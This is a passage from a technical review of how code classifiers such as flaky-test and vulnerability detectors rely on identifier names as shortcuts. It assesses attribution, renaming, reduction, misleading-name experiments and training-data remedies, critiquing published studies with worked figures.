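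Li and colleagues found that tokens with high attributions also tended to have high Cond-Idf scores, and they conclude that reliance on project-specific words causes the poor results on new projects. The correlation isn't enough to support that conclusion, since rare words can rank high on both measures for the reasons above. The remedies they tried raised accuracy on new projects by less than one percentage point, so either the remedies didn't remove the reliance or something else causes most of the loss.

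### Checking attribution against a known answer

An attribution method can also miss a shortcut that the classifier is known to use. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tested for this by adding 20% more examples to ordinary text data, such as film reviews. Each added example contained an invented token that determined its label. A classifier trained on this mixture got nearly 100% of the test examples containing the invented token right, while one trained on the original data got 50%. The first classifier must therefore have used the invented token, so a good attribution method should rank that token first.

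The table shows how often each method did so for BERT, a language model with the same architecture as CodeBERT. The ranges cover three data sets.

| Method | Planted token ranked first |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 29–59% |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of mask tokens | 69–99% |
| Size of the gradient at the input | 99% |

The second row is for the classifier's output before it is converted into a probability. The results almost reversed for an older type of network. Integrated gradients found the token nearly every time, while the size of the gradient found it in only 37% of cases on one data set. A method therefore has to pass the test on the type of classifier it will explain.

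Li and colleagues also used a baseline of zeros, but the poor result in the first row doesn't directly apply to their method. Bastings and colleagues summed each token's signed attributions, so positive and negative values could cancel, whereas Li and colleagues summed absolute values. Neither study shows how well summing absolute values finds a planted token in CodeBERT.

In vulnerability detection, the known flawed lines can also be used to check what a classifier relies on. *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) compared them with the lines that received the most weight, using a version of Jaccard similarity in which 1 means that all the weight is on the flawed lines. LineVul, trained and tested on BigVul, had an F1 of 0.91, but its alignment score was only 0.10 when the weights were computed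 with integrated gradients.

Alignment can be low even when the flawed line stands out clearly, so that number looks worse than it is. If a 20-line function has one flawed line with a weight of 1 and each other line has a weight of 0.2, the alignment is 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 0.21. If all the lines had equal weight, it would be 0.05. The researchers also cut long functions off at 510 tokens, which affected about 40% of the vulnerable ones, so the detector may never have received some of the flawed lines.

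In one example from Pintore and colleagues, a function overflows a buffer through `strcpy`, but a detector trained on Devign gave more weight to other lines, including one with `memcpy`. They suggest that the detector learned to associate `memcpy` with flaws, since it occurs in 766 of Devign's vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36. This is possible, but `memcpy` may be just as common in the harmless functions, so that count is also needed to tell whether it predicts the label.

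### Renaming the test code

Renaming is an intervention: it changes the names and measures what happens. Chiu tried it on the Devign classifiers described in the previous section. The program replaced every identifier in the test functions with the same placeholder and left the training data alone. A short C function would change like this:

```c
void set_name(char *dst, char *src) { strcpy(dst, src); }

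void ID(char *ID, char *ID) { ID(ID, ID); }
```

This renaming does not preserve the code's semantics. The second version doesn't compile, because both parameters have the same name. It has also lost `strcpy`, a standard library function that means the same in every project.

These are the PR-AUC scores before and after. Chiu calculated the changes before rounding.

| Features | Random split | Renamed | Change | FFmpeg to QEMU | Renamed | Change |
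|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.634 | 0.525 | −0.108 | 0.423 | 0.444 | +0.021 |
| Five code measures | 0.638 | 0.550 | −0.088 | 0.434 | 0.461 | +0.028 |
| Measures, tokens and pairs | 0.642 | 0.549 | −0.093 | 0.436 | 0.458 | +0.023 |

On the random split, the token classifier lost about three fifths of its advantage over the base rate of 0.456. Chiu takes the losses as evidence that specific names contribute to the ranking.

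The second row makes this hard to accept as it stands. The classifier in that row uses only five measures: the number of non-blank lines, an estimate of the number of branches, the number of tokens, the depth of nested braces, and the number of parameters. Replacing one name with another changes none of these, so the classifier's score should have stayed the same, but it fell by 0.088.

Something other than the names must have changed. The placeholder may have added tokens. If it were written `<ID>`, a simple tokenizer would count it as three tokens, and `strcpy(dst, src);` would go from 7 tokens to 13. Or the keyword list may have omitted a word such as `while`, in which case the program would have replaced it and lowered the branch estimate. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

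The drop of 0.108 therefore doesn't show how much the classifier relies on names. Subtracting 0.088 doesn't solve the problem, because the unknown change may have affected the tokens and the measures by different amounts. The same doubt applies to the small gains on QEMU. Chiu suggests that renaming removed misleading project-specific names, but the classifier that uses no names gained the most.

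The placeholder never occurs in the training data, so even a flawless version of this test would make the token classifier judge each function by its keywords, numbers and punctuation alone, which it never learned to do. A classifier trained on renamed code might score higher than 0.525, because it would learn to use what remains. Retraining is therefore the way to measure how much the names add to the other information in the code, since renaming only at test time measures how much one trained classifier depends on them.

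A better renaming program would parse the code, rename each variable consistently, and leave library functions alone. It would take the new names from the training vocabulary so that the classifier has seen each one before. These names can have their own associations with the label, so the experimenter should repeat the test with several random sets of names and report how much the results vary.

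### Deleting code while the prediction holds

Reduction is based on delta debugging, which programmers use to shorten an input that crashes a program. The procedure splits the code into parts and runs the classifier on each part alone, then on the code with each part removed. Whenever the prediction stays the same, the procedure continues with the smaller version. If every smaller version changes the prediction, it splits the code into finer parts. It stops when removing any single token would change the prediction.

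Suppose a classifier flags any test containing "orion", and one test has the tokens "test", "orion", "client", "port", "submit", "job", "sleep" and "finished". The classifier still flags the test when it is cut to its first four tokens, and again when it is cut to its first two. It doesn't flag "test" alone but does flag "orion", so four runs narrow the eight tokens down to one.

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, applied this to four neural networks. One of them, Code2Vec, predicts a method's name from its body. It correctly named this method from an Android app `onCreate`:

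```java
@Override
public void onCreate(Bundle savedInstanceState) {
    super.onCreate(savedInstanceState);
    setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);
}
```

Deleting one character at a time, the procedure arrived at this:

```java
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

Code2Vec still predicted `onCreate` without the layout call, which is a sign of Android code, or the word `super`, which is a sign that the method extends an inherited one. The call to another method named `onCreate` was enough for this prediction, though the probability fell from 1.00 to 0.79.

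Across the four networks, the procedure removed on average between 61% and 94% of the tokens it was allowed to remove. It removed about the same share whether the prediction was wrong (65%) or correct (63%), so having few tokens left doesn't show that a prediction is wrong. Reducing one method took up to 106 seconds on average for Code2Vec, the slowest network. At that rate, 200 examples take about six hours. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022) puts the time for 10,000 functions at hundreds of hours.

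In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) applied reduction to vulnerability detectors. They required every shortened version to compile, then tested whether the original flaw was still there, mostly with Infer, a program that finds bugs by analysing code. In one example, a loop copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. The detector still flagged the function after reduction had removed the copying statement.

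The researchers counted a detection only if the flaw survived in the reduced code. The ranges below cover three types of neural network.

| Data set | Recall | Recall, counting only surviving flaws |
|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (artificial programs) | 95–100% | 58–63% |
| Juliet (artificial programs) | 99–100% | 76–77% |
| Functions from GitHub projects | 55–70% | 46–61% |

Before training two of the three networks, Suneja and colleagues replaced function and variable names with fixed words such as "Func" and "Var". Those two networks did about as badly as the third, so a detector can use shortcuts even without the original names.

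The right-hand column may still overstate how often the detectors rely on the flaw. The shortened code must compile, which can keep a flaw in place by accident, and about 13% of the correctly flagged GitHub functions couldn't be shortened at all. But the check can also understate this reliance. If a flawed statement and a suspicious name would each be enough for a prediction, the procedure may delete the statement and keep the name, even though the detector used both.

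In the Orion example, the outcome can depend on an arbitrary choice of which half of the code to try first. Suppose "orion" and "sleep" are each enough for the classifier to flag the test. A procedure that tries the first half first ends with "orion", which would make a reader suspect a shortcut. If it tries the second half first, it ends with "sleep", and the reader would be reassured.

Real reduction programs also keep different parts of the same code. Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022), in *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, reduced one method named `main` with three programs. One kept a call to `Main` in the body, another kept the argument name `args`, and the third kept the method's signature.

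They also tested whether the tokens that survived reduction matter in the full code. Renaming any one variable changed 11% to 14% of predictions, while renaming only variables that often survived changed 15% to 38%. Surviving tokens were therefore more influential than average, but most predictions didn't depend on any one of them.

The classifier's confidence can change a lot while its prediction stays the same. In *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code* (Rabin, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), deleting tokens at some step raised the probability of the predicted label by at least 0.1 in 32% to 42% of examples for two vulnerability detectors. Recording the probability at every step shows these changes. However, high confidence on the tokens left at the end means little. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) reports that language classifiers stayed about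 as confident when reduction had left only one or two words, which often made no sense to people.

Reduction also needs a prediction that depends on words in the input. If a classifier labels an empty test "stable", reduction may delete every word from any test labeled "stable" without changing the prediction. Running the classifier on empty input shows which of the two labels has predictions worth reducing.

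### A combined protocol

A classifier can depend heavily on names and still work on new projects. If it flags tests that call `sleep` or `waitForServer`, renaming those functions will lower its score, but many other projects use the same names. The protocol below therefore separates project-specific names from common ones and compares known projects with new ones.

1. **Plant a shortcut.** Copy some training examples, rename one local variable in each copy to one of two invented words, and choose the label according to the word. Train a second classifier on the enlarged data and confirm that it gets new planted examples right. Attribution should then rank the invented word first, swapping the two words should reverse the prediction, and reduction should keep the word. If CodeBERT splits the word into fragments, combine their attributions. It is worth planting a pair of words as well. Bastings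 and colleagues found that one method located a single token every time but had a precision of only 0.35 on a two-token shortcut.

2. **List the suspects.** Run the attribution method that passed the first step on a few hundred examples from known and new projects. For each of the weightiest tokens, record how many training projects contain it. Compare the list with tokens picked at random from the same examples.

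3. **Check the renaming program.** Apply it to the test code and run a classifier that uses only measures such as line count and token count. Its outputs must not change at all. Compile a sample of the renamed code too.

4. **Rename two groups separately.** The first group contains names found in at most three training projects. The second contains common names with about the same total number of occurrences. Score both versions on known and new projects.

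5. **Reduce a sample of flagged examples.** Use two different deletion orders and read what remains. For vulnerabilities, check whether the flaw is still there.

The fourth step provides the most direct evidence about project-specific names. Suppose it gives these MCC scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Test code | Original names | Project-specific names replaced | Common names replaced |
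|---|---|---|---|
| Known projects | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| New projects | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

On known projects, replacing the project-specific names lowers the score from 0.58 to 0.36, while replacing the common names lowers it by only 0.05. Since 0.36 is close to the 0.34 on new projects, the project-specific names probably account for most of the gap. If the score had stayed at 0.58, near-copies or harder test code would be more likely explanations. Replacing the common names on new projects lowers the score by 0.07, so some of what the classifier learned from them is useful outside the training projects.

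## Telling a shortcut from a useful name

A renaming experiment measures how much a classifier depends on names, but not whether that dependence is justified. A classifier that relies on `sleep` may have learned something about tests in general, but one that relies on the project name "oozie" has only learned where some flaky tests came from.

Researchers who study vulnerability detectors disagree about which names are shortcuts. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, count calls to risky system functions as real features of vulnerable code and identifier names as spurious ones, although `memcpy` is also a name. Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, treat the names of library functions as spurious in general, but they call the functions `av_malloc` and `av_freep` causal in their example of a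 memory leak. The kind of name evidently isn't enough to identify a shortcut, so each name needs its own check.

### Two questions about each word

If the link between a word and the label has no reason that holds in other projects, the word is a shortcut for any classifier meant for those projects.

If it does, the second question is whether the rest of the code is enough to determine the answer. If so, a good classifier should give the same answer when the name is missing or wrong. If not, the name is legitimate evidence, even though a badly chosen one will occasionally cause a mistake.

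| Word | Reason that holds in other projects? | Answer available without the word? |
|---|---|---|
| sleep | Yes, a fixed wait may be too short | Rarely |
| random | Yes, random values differ between runs | Often |
| malloc | Yes, C programs have to free the memory they allocate | Often |
| job | Unknown | Probably |
| oozie | No | If at all, only there |

A "yes" to the first question needs evidence as well as a plausible story, because people can invent a story for almost any word. One way to check is to compare, within each project, the share of flaky tests among those with the word and among those without it. Suppose 20 projects allow this comparison for "sleep", and in 16 of them the share is higher for tests with the word. If the word had nothing to do with flakiness, a result of 16 or more would occur about 0.6% of the time. Differences between projects can't explain this result, because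 each comparison stays within one project.

There are good reasons to expect such a result for `sleep`. Berndt and colleagues found tests at SAP that call `time.sleep(n)` to wait for an external task. They replaced every number with the same placeholder so that their classifier would treat all such calls alike. The forest of Haben and colleagues flagged some flaky tests that developers hadn't marked. One of them, in python-telegram-bot, contains "Thread", "sleep" and "idle", and it failed because of a concurrency problem. Since `sleep` is a library function, its name identifies the operation, and the rest of the code rarely shows that a test waits.

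The other unmarked test contains "dict" many times. Haben and colleagues attribute the link to the order of items in Python dictionaries, which has varied between versions. But dictionaries have kept insertion order since Python 3.7, so this explanation applies only to code that runs on older versions.

For "random", the code around the word matters more:

```python
def test_mean():
    data = [random.random() for _ in range(100)]
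    assert abs(mean(data) - 0.5) < 0.05
```

This test fails in about 8% of runs. If its first line were `random.seed(7)`, it would give the same result every time, so a classifier that uses "random" should also check for a seed. The token can also come from an unrelated name. Berndt and colleagues give an example test that calls `waitForRandomStringFromRemote`, where the remote connection is at least as likely to cause failures as the random string.

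Functions such as `malloc` reserve memory, and a program has to release it with `free` to avoid a leak, as *Context-Enhanced Vulnerability Detection Based on Large Language Model* (2025) explains. This is true in every C project, but most code that allocates memory is correct. Das and colleagues print a flawed program and its repaired version, which differ in one line:

```c
data = (int *)ALLOCA(10);               // flawed: room for 10 bytes
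data = (int *)ALLOCA(10*sizeof(int));   // repaired: room for 10 integers
```

Both versions then copy ten integers into `data` with `memcpy(data, source, 10*sizeof(int))`. That line already contains "sizeof" and "int", so the two versions have the same bag of words. The names are a good reason to inspect the code, but they can't show which version is flawed. When Das and colleagues removed flaws from programs in this way, five detectors still predicted a vulnerability in about 84% of cases on average.

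The word "job" had the highest information gain in the flaky-test data of Pinto and colleagues, but all the flaky tests containing it came from Hadoop and Oozie. Even if tests containing the word were flaky more often than other tests in both projects, that would happen by chance one time in four. The word also has other meanings, such as a vacancy in recruitment software. If the flakiness is really caused by waiting for remote work, the tests should also contain calls that submit the work and wait for it, and a classifier could look for those calls instead.

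"Oozie" is a product name, so there is no reason to expect it to predict flakiness in unrelated software. It may not even help within Oozie, because stable tests there could contain the name as often as flaky ones.

### The case for using names

Programmers use names to record what code is for, which the instructions alone may not reveal. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked language models to summarise Python classes before and after removing the meaningful names. GPT-4o correctly described one class as a Minesweeper game when it had the original names, but after they were removed it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game. GPT-4o's average score for class summaries, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 87.3 to 58.7. The other three models lost between 11 and 20 points.

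Scores for programming contest solutions hardly changed, with GPT-4o's falling from 73.4 to 70.1. Names in those programs are typically about two characters long, compared with eight in the classes, and the purpose is usually clear from the algorithm itself. GPT-4o also graded all the summaries, so the exact scores are less reliable than the contrast between the two kinds of code.

A fault is a difference between what code does and what it should do, so knowing the code's purpose helps in finding one. If a function named `is_within_limit` returns true for values above the limit, its name may be the only sign of the mistake. Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names helped human programmers find such defects faster, though the benefit depended on the task and the programmers' experience.

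Names may also be a classifier's only evidence about code outside the snippet. For example, a test might call `resetDatabase()`, whose body is somewhere else. Berndt and colleagues point out that side effects of such helper functions can make a test flaky even though the test's own code doesn't show them.

Shen and colleagues measured how much these outside names help. They added a line that gave each outside function or variable a new local name, then used the new name in the rest of the snippet. Four language models were 2.3 to 3.8 percentage points less accurate at matching these snippets to descriptions than at matching snippets with a similar amount of irrelevant code added. The original names still appeared once, in the added line, so removing them entirely might have lowered accuracy further.

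More context can partly replace a name. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tested three language models on 175,864 methods whose names a program had scrambled. The models were best at proposing suitable names when they also received the rest of the class and the methods one call away. This helps a classifier only if it receives that context, and the flaky-test classifiers described so far usually don't.

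Some researchers deliberately look for useful words. *NeuroFlake* describes a system that searches the training data for tokens associated with flakiness, such as those for locks and asynchronous waits, and supplies them to a language model. The system achieved an F1 of 0.693 on FlakeBench, compared with 0.658 for the best earlier method. But a statistical search can also pick out a product name, so the first question still applies to the selected tokens.

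### Face/Off: when names contradict the code

The main argument against names is that a model may follow them even when they contradict the code. Shen and colleagues tested this with Face/Off, a framework that renames the functions, parameters and variables defined in a snippet without changing the program's structure or behaviour. The new names are similar to the originals, placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, or misleading names taken from an unrelated snippet.

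In code-document matching, a model decides whether a description fits a piece of code. Half the descriptions are correct, so guessing gives 50%. These are the accuracies:

| Model | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3% | 71.5% | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 94.0% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% | 86.6% | 85.3% | 73.1% |
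| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 84.7% | 79.7% | 67.9% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives a figure of about 71.5% for GPT-3.5 with anonymous names, so small differences in this table mean little. Most of the errors came from models rejecting correct descriptions. With misleading names, GPT-3.5 accepted only 15% of the correct descriptions. The loss of useful information could alone cause this, so the result doesn't prove that the names misled the model.

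A second experiment separates these explanations. The model received two descriptions, the correct one and the one belonging to the snippet that supplied the misleading names, and had to choose between them:

| Model | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
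| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

Anonymous names barely lowered the accuracy of the last three models, so the remaining code was enough for them to choose correctly. Misleading names lowered their accuracy by 20 to 25 points, as they often chose the description that matched the names even though they could have answered from the code. GPT-3.5 fell almost to chance with misleading names, but part of that drop came from missing information, since it also did worse with anonymous names.

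The effect also appeared when models wrote code. One unfinished function was meant to compute the average distance of numbers from their mean. GPT-3.5 completed it correctly whether it had the original names or placeholders. When Shen and colleagues renamed the function `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code to count even and odd numbers instead.

CodeBERT, the basis of several classifiers discussed earlier, was even more sensitive to names in a search task. Its score, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct snippet, fell from 0.93 with original names to 0.73 with anonymous names and 0.37 with misleading ones.

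#### When the code settles the answer

Descriptions and searches concern what code is for, so names can legitimately help with them. Shen and colleagues therefore added a control in which names shouldn't matter. They selected 317 variables from 217 projects whose types were clear from the surrounding code. For example, a variable that starts as an empty list and only gains items is a list, even if its name is `count`. Three models chose the type from 15 options:

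| Variable's name | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

No difference from the original names was statistically significant, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with misleading names. The models could evidently disregard a bad name when the code gave a simple answer. But the control changed only one variable's name at a time, whereas the main experiments changed all the local names, which may explain part of the smaller effect. Most of the types were also simple, such as numbers and text.

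#### Attempts to reduce the effect

Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy on code summaries. The first changed the prompt by showing the model examples with altered names, telling it to replace the names with placeholders before answering, or both. This raised several scores with misleading names and hardly affected the scores with original names, but it didn't close the gap for any model.

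In the second, they trained smaller models on code with anonymous names. The scores below measure how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model and training data | Original names | Misleading names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, original | 19.5 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| CodeBERT, anonymous | 18.5 | 13.8 | 4.7 |
| CodeBERT, half of each | 19.3 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| CodeT5, original | 22.6 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
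| CodeT5, anonymous | 20.9 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
| CodeT5, half of each | 22.7 | 12.3 | 10.4 |

Training on anonymous code roughly halved the gap but lowered performance on ordinary code by one to two points. Training on a mix of anonymous and ordinary code avoided most of that drop but helped much less with misleading names.

#### How far the results carry over

The large models in the main experiments date from 2024 and are old by December 2026, so the effects may differ in size for current models. Misleading names are also a stress test, and Shen and colleagues don't estimate how often such names occur in real projects.

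Results for somewhat newer models are mixed. Le and colleagues asked models to predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on its names. On a set of 37 complex classes, DeepSeek V3's score fell only from 90.0% to 88.8% with misleading names, but it fell to 69.3% with hard-to-distinguish names such as `11111111`. Names also seem to help models recall memorised answers. When the researchers changed the inputs of contest programs, Llama 4 Maverick still gave the old output for nine of them, but for only three when the names were misleading.

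People may be less easily misled by names than models are. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared small models with 50 students who had predicted the output of short functions in an earlier study. The students were right 40.5% of the time with original names and 38.0% with misleading ones. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters scored 63.8% with original names, 64.2% with meaningless ones and 51.8% with misleading ones.

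There is less evidence on larger recent models. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. Copying a wrong name is a less serious error than misjudging what the code does. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) covers a task closer to classification, recognising which algorithm a piece of code implements. Random names improved the models' precision, perhaps because the models could no longer mistake a method for a sorting algorithm based on the name "sort". They still recognised most of the algorithms.

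Rahman and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for the classifiers in this field. They changed names in the code used to test vulnerability detectors. CodeBERT's F1 on BigVul was 0.36 with the original code. It fell only to 0.32 with random variable names, but to 0.21 with names common in training functions that had the opposite label. Testing with random names alone would have missed most of the model's dependence on names.

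Rahman and colleagues also inserted unreachable calls to library functions that were common under the opposite label. This lowered the F1 to 0.10, about what flagging every function gets on BigVul. The result suggests that calls affected CodeBERT's predictions even when they could not run. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that the names of library functions are spurious features, because a call to `malloc` that does run can leak memory.

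### A real reason that gives developers nothing to do

The token "virtual" at SAP is an example of good evidence that isn't useful advice. The word mostly refers to virtual tables, whose data are on another system. If that system responds slowly or not at all, a test can fail even though the code has no fault. The same could happen wherever software depends on remote data.

In a balanced sample from SAP's dedicated rerun experiment, "virtual" occurred in 422 of 652 flaky tests and 24 of 652 stable ones. Berndt and colleagues calculate that flagging every test with the word would have a precision of about 95%. But the full data contain 34,311 stable tests. If the word is as common among them as in the stable sample, the rule would wrongly flag about 1,260 of them, and its precision would be 25%.

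The remote tables may not explain the whole association. Other top tokens, such as "doquery2" and "sameresults", come from a function that this feature's tests share, so "virtual" may partly identify that group of tests. Berndt and colleagues put none of the 47 flaky-test repairs they examined in the "network" category, but eight repairs extended a time limit, which a developer might do to deal with a slow remote system. Comparing tests in the group that use virtual tables with those that don't would show how much the tables themselves matter.

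Even if remote tables are the whole explanation, a warning about "virtual" doesn't help the developer. SAP has to test virtual tables, so developers can't avoid the word, and they can't work out what to change from a probability of flakiness. A warning about `sleep` is more useful, because a developer can often replace a fixed wait with one that ends when the task finishes.

The word could still help a team decide which tests to rerun. By the estimate above, the rule would select about 1,685 tests, or 5% of the total, and these would include 65% of the known flaky ones.

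### One codebase or many

A classifier for one codebase can reasonably use names specific to that codebase. If "virtual" separates flaky from stable tests at SAP, it doesn't matter that the word means something else in other companies' code. The team still has to check that the word separates tests within the codebase, which "oozie" may not do in Oozie. They also have to retrain the classifier as the code changes. Haben and colleagues likewise suggest that a model may have to stay within one project, because the causes of flakiness and the words associated with them differ between projects.

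A classifier meant for many codebases should not rely on such names. In C++, `virtual` marks functions that a subclass can override, so a rule about `virtual` learned from SAP's tests would flag C++ tests because of their class design. The classifier can keep words like `sleep` and `malloc`, whose meaning comes from a language or a standard library, if they also predict the label within projects it wasn't trained on.

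Some names fall between these cases. If ten products at one company use the same in-house testing library, a function name from that library can be good evidence in all ten and meaningless anywhere else. So the "other projects" in the first question are the ones where the classifier will run.

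## Repairing the training data

A classifier meant for many codebases shouldn't rely on a name like "oozie", but it will learn to if that name predicts the label in its training data. An experimenter can weaken such shortcuts by changing the training examples without changing the learning method. All the remedies below assume that the experimenter has already removed duplicates. The last column covers only the studies discussed here.

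| Remedy | Shortcut it weakens | Main cost | Evidence from unseen projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance labels within each project | Anything that identifies the project | Discarded examples | None |
| Add projects | Names from any one project | Collecting and labelling code | Small gains for most models |
| Correct labels | Signs of how the labels were made | Experts' time | None for this step alone |
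| Replace names with placeholders | The replaced names | Information in those names | None |
| Rename at random during training | The renamed words | Longer training | None |
| Train on counterfactual pairs | Everything the two versions share | Writing and checking pairs | None for code |

### Balancing labels within each project

If every project has the same share of flaky tests, knowing which project a test comes from doesn't help to predict its label. Suppose the training data come from two imaginary projects, Orion and Vega. The experimenter discards tests at random until the shares match:

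| | Orion, flaky | Orion, stable | Vega, flaky | Vega, stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 540 |
| Balanced at 50% flaky | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Balanced at 20% flaky | 5 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 125 |

In the original data, a rule that flags every Orion test has an MCC of 0.79. In both balanced versions its MCC is 0.

Balancing at 50% flaky tests removes 460 of the 540 tests, including 80 of the 120 flaky ones. Balancing at 20% keeps more tests overall but only 25 flaky ones. The lower share may still be the better choice because, according to *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of vulnerability detection, a perfectly balanced training set can bias a model towards classifying code as vulnerable.

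Weighting the tests balances the data without discarding any of it. If each stable Orion test counts five times and each flaky Vega test counts 20 times, flaky tests make up 50% of the total weight in each project. But one wrong label among Vega's flaky tests then does as much damage as 20 wrong labels among its stable ones.

Balancing the data takes less work while collecting it. Pinto and colleagues didn't match their stable tests to the flaky ones by project, although their pool had 729 stable tests from Oozie and 4,475 from Hadoop. Matching would have kept up to 1,217 of the 1,403 flaky tests, and the project's name would no longer have predicted the label. A classifier could still have used the fact that the flaky tests' code was older, or shortcuts within a project, such as the name of a component with many flaky tests.

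*Direction for Detection* also reports that project-balanced sampling doesn't seem to help, but that is a different remedy. In *DiverseVul*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested a sampler that picks a project at random and then picks any function from it. Each project contributes equally, but its share of vulnerable functions doesn't change. If this sampler were applied to Orion and Vega, the rule that flags every Orion test would still have an MCC of 0.79. On 95 projects kept out of training, the sampler lowered CodeBERT's F1 from 0.12 to 0.07, and the two other models tested also got worse.

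### Adding projects and correcting labels

A product name is less useful to a classifier when its project makes up less of the data. In the first Orion example, 80 of 1,000 tests came from Orion and half of those were flaky, so using the token "orion" reduced the training loss by 44%. If the experimenter adds 9,000 tests from other projects, 5% of them flaky, the reduction falls to 3%. If the 9,000 tests come from the same projects in the same proportions, the reduction stays at 44%. But new projects have their own names, and a large network can memorise many of them, so adding projects weakens each shortcut without removing any.

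Chen and colleagues provide a test on projects that were really new. They trained eleven models on a merger of five older vulnerability data sets, then trained them again after adding their own data, which include 295 projects missing from the older sets. These are F1 scores on the 95 unseen projects:

| Model | Older data | With the added projects |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.062 | 0.119 |
| PolyCoder | 0.041 | 0.114 |
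| CodeT5 Small | 0.080 | 0.094 |
| NatGen | 0.097 | 0.093 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.061 | 0.088 |

Ten of the eleven models improved, but the average F1 went from slightly below to slightly above what a model would get by flagging every function as vulnerable. That baseline is 0.07, since the published scores imply that about 3.6% of the test functions are vulnerable. The new data also added about 180,000 functions, so the gain may come partly from having more examples. Training on the same number of functions drawn from 300 projects and from 600 would separate the effect of more projects from the effect of more examples.

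Wrong labels can also create project shortcuts. Chen and colleagues read samples of functions labelled vulnerable and found that many of BigVul's commits from Chromium and Android were unrelated to fixing vulnerabilities. Each function mislabelled this way strengthens the link between those projects' names and the label "vulnerable". Correcting the labels weakens that link and reduces noise.

#### "Data and Context Matter"

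*Data and Context Matter* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2025) introduces VulGate, a data set with more projects and cleaner labels. It merges ten older collections with newly gathered code and contains 236,663 functions from 792 projects. About half of the functions are vulnerable. The researchers removed duplicates and mislabelled functions, and included harmless functions that closely resemble vulnerable ones. Collecting and processing the data took about three months, and three security experts spent another 100 person-hours checking parts of it.

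They then tested the code models CodeBERT, which can read 512 tokens at a time, and UniXcoder, which can read 1,024, on three separate sets of functions. The last column can be calculated from the share of vulnerable functions.

| Test set | Vulnerable | F1, CodeBERT | F1, UniXcoder | F1, flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2024 and 2025 | 4% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| PrimeVul | 51% | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
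| Written by the language model Claude | 50% | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Safdar and colleagues call these scores a breakthrough in generalization, contrasting their 0.87 and 0.89 on PrimeVul with the 0.21 that Ding and colleagues reported for CodeBERT. But only 2.7% of the functions in Ding and colleagues' test set were vulnerable. At that base rate, with the same recall and false alarm rate, both of Safdar and colleagues' models would have an F1 of about 0.26. That is still above 0.21, even though Ding and colleagues had trained their model on PrimeVul itself, but the difference falls from at least 0.66 to about 0.05.

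It's also unclear how many of the test projects were new. The researchers removed functions that overlapped with their training data, but they don't report removing whole projects. Linux is one of the largest projects in BigVul, which is part of VulGate. Only the functions written by Claude were clearly from outside the training projects. On those functions, UniXcoder had a lower F1 than flagging every function as vulnerable would give, but its precision of 0.92 and recall of 0.50 give an MCC of about 0.5, so it had learned something useful. CodeBERT was close to chance.

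The Linux result is the most encouraging, at least for new code in a known project. Its cause is unclear because the researchers didn't test the same models on these test sets after training them on fewer projects or on uncorrected labels.

### Replacing names with placeholders

Replacing variable names keeps a classifier from using the originals. In *Embedding Java Classes with code2vec*, Compton, Frank and colleagues (2020) trained the Code2Vec network on about 13.7 million Java methods with all the variable names replaced. One version used placeholders that show each variable's scope and type, such as `param_string_1`. Another used random strings of letters, which the network treats as unknown words. For comparison, they trained a third network on the same number of methods with their original names.

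The researchers used each network to turn Java files into lists of numbers, then trained a simple classifier on those numbers for seven tasks. The scores are kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Task | Original names | Type placeholders | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell OpenCV code from Spring code | 0.952 | 0.959 | 0.991 |
| Recognise the kind of algorithm | 0.699 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
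| Detect duplicate files | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.926 |
| Detect duplicate functions | 0.645 | 0.634 | 0.657 |
| Detect files with bugs | 0.265 | 0.272 | 0.285 |
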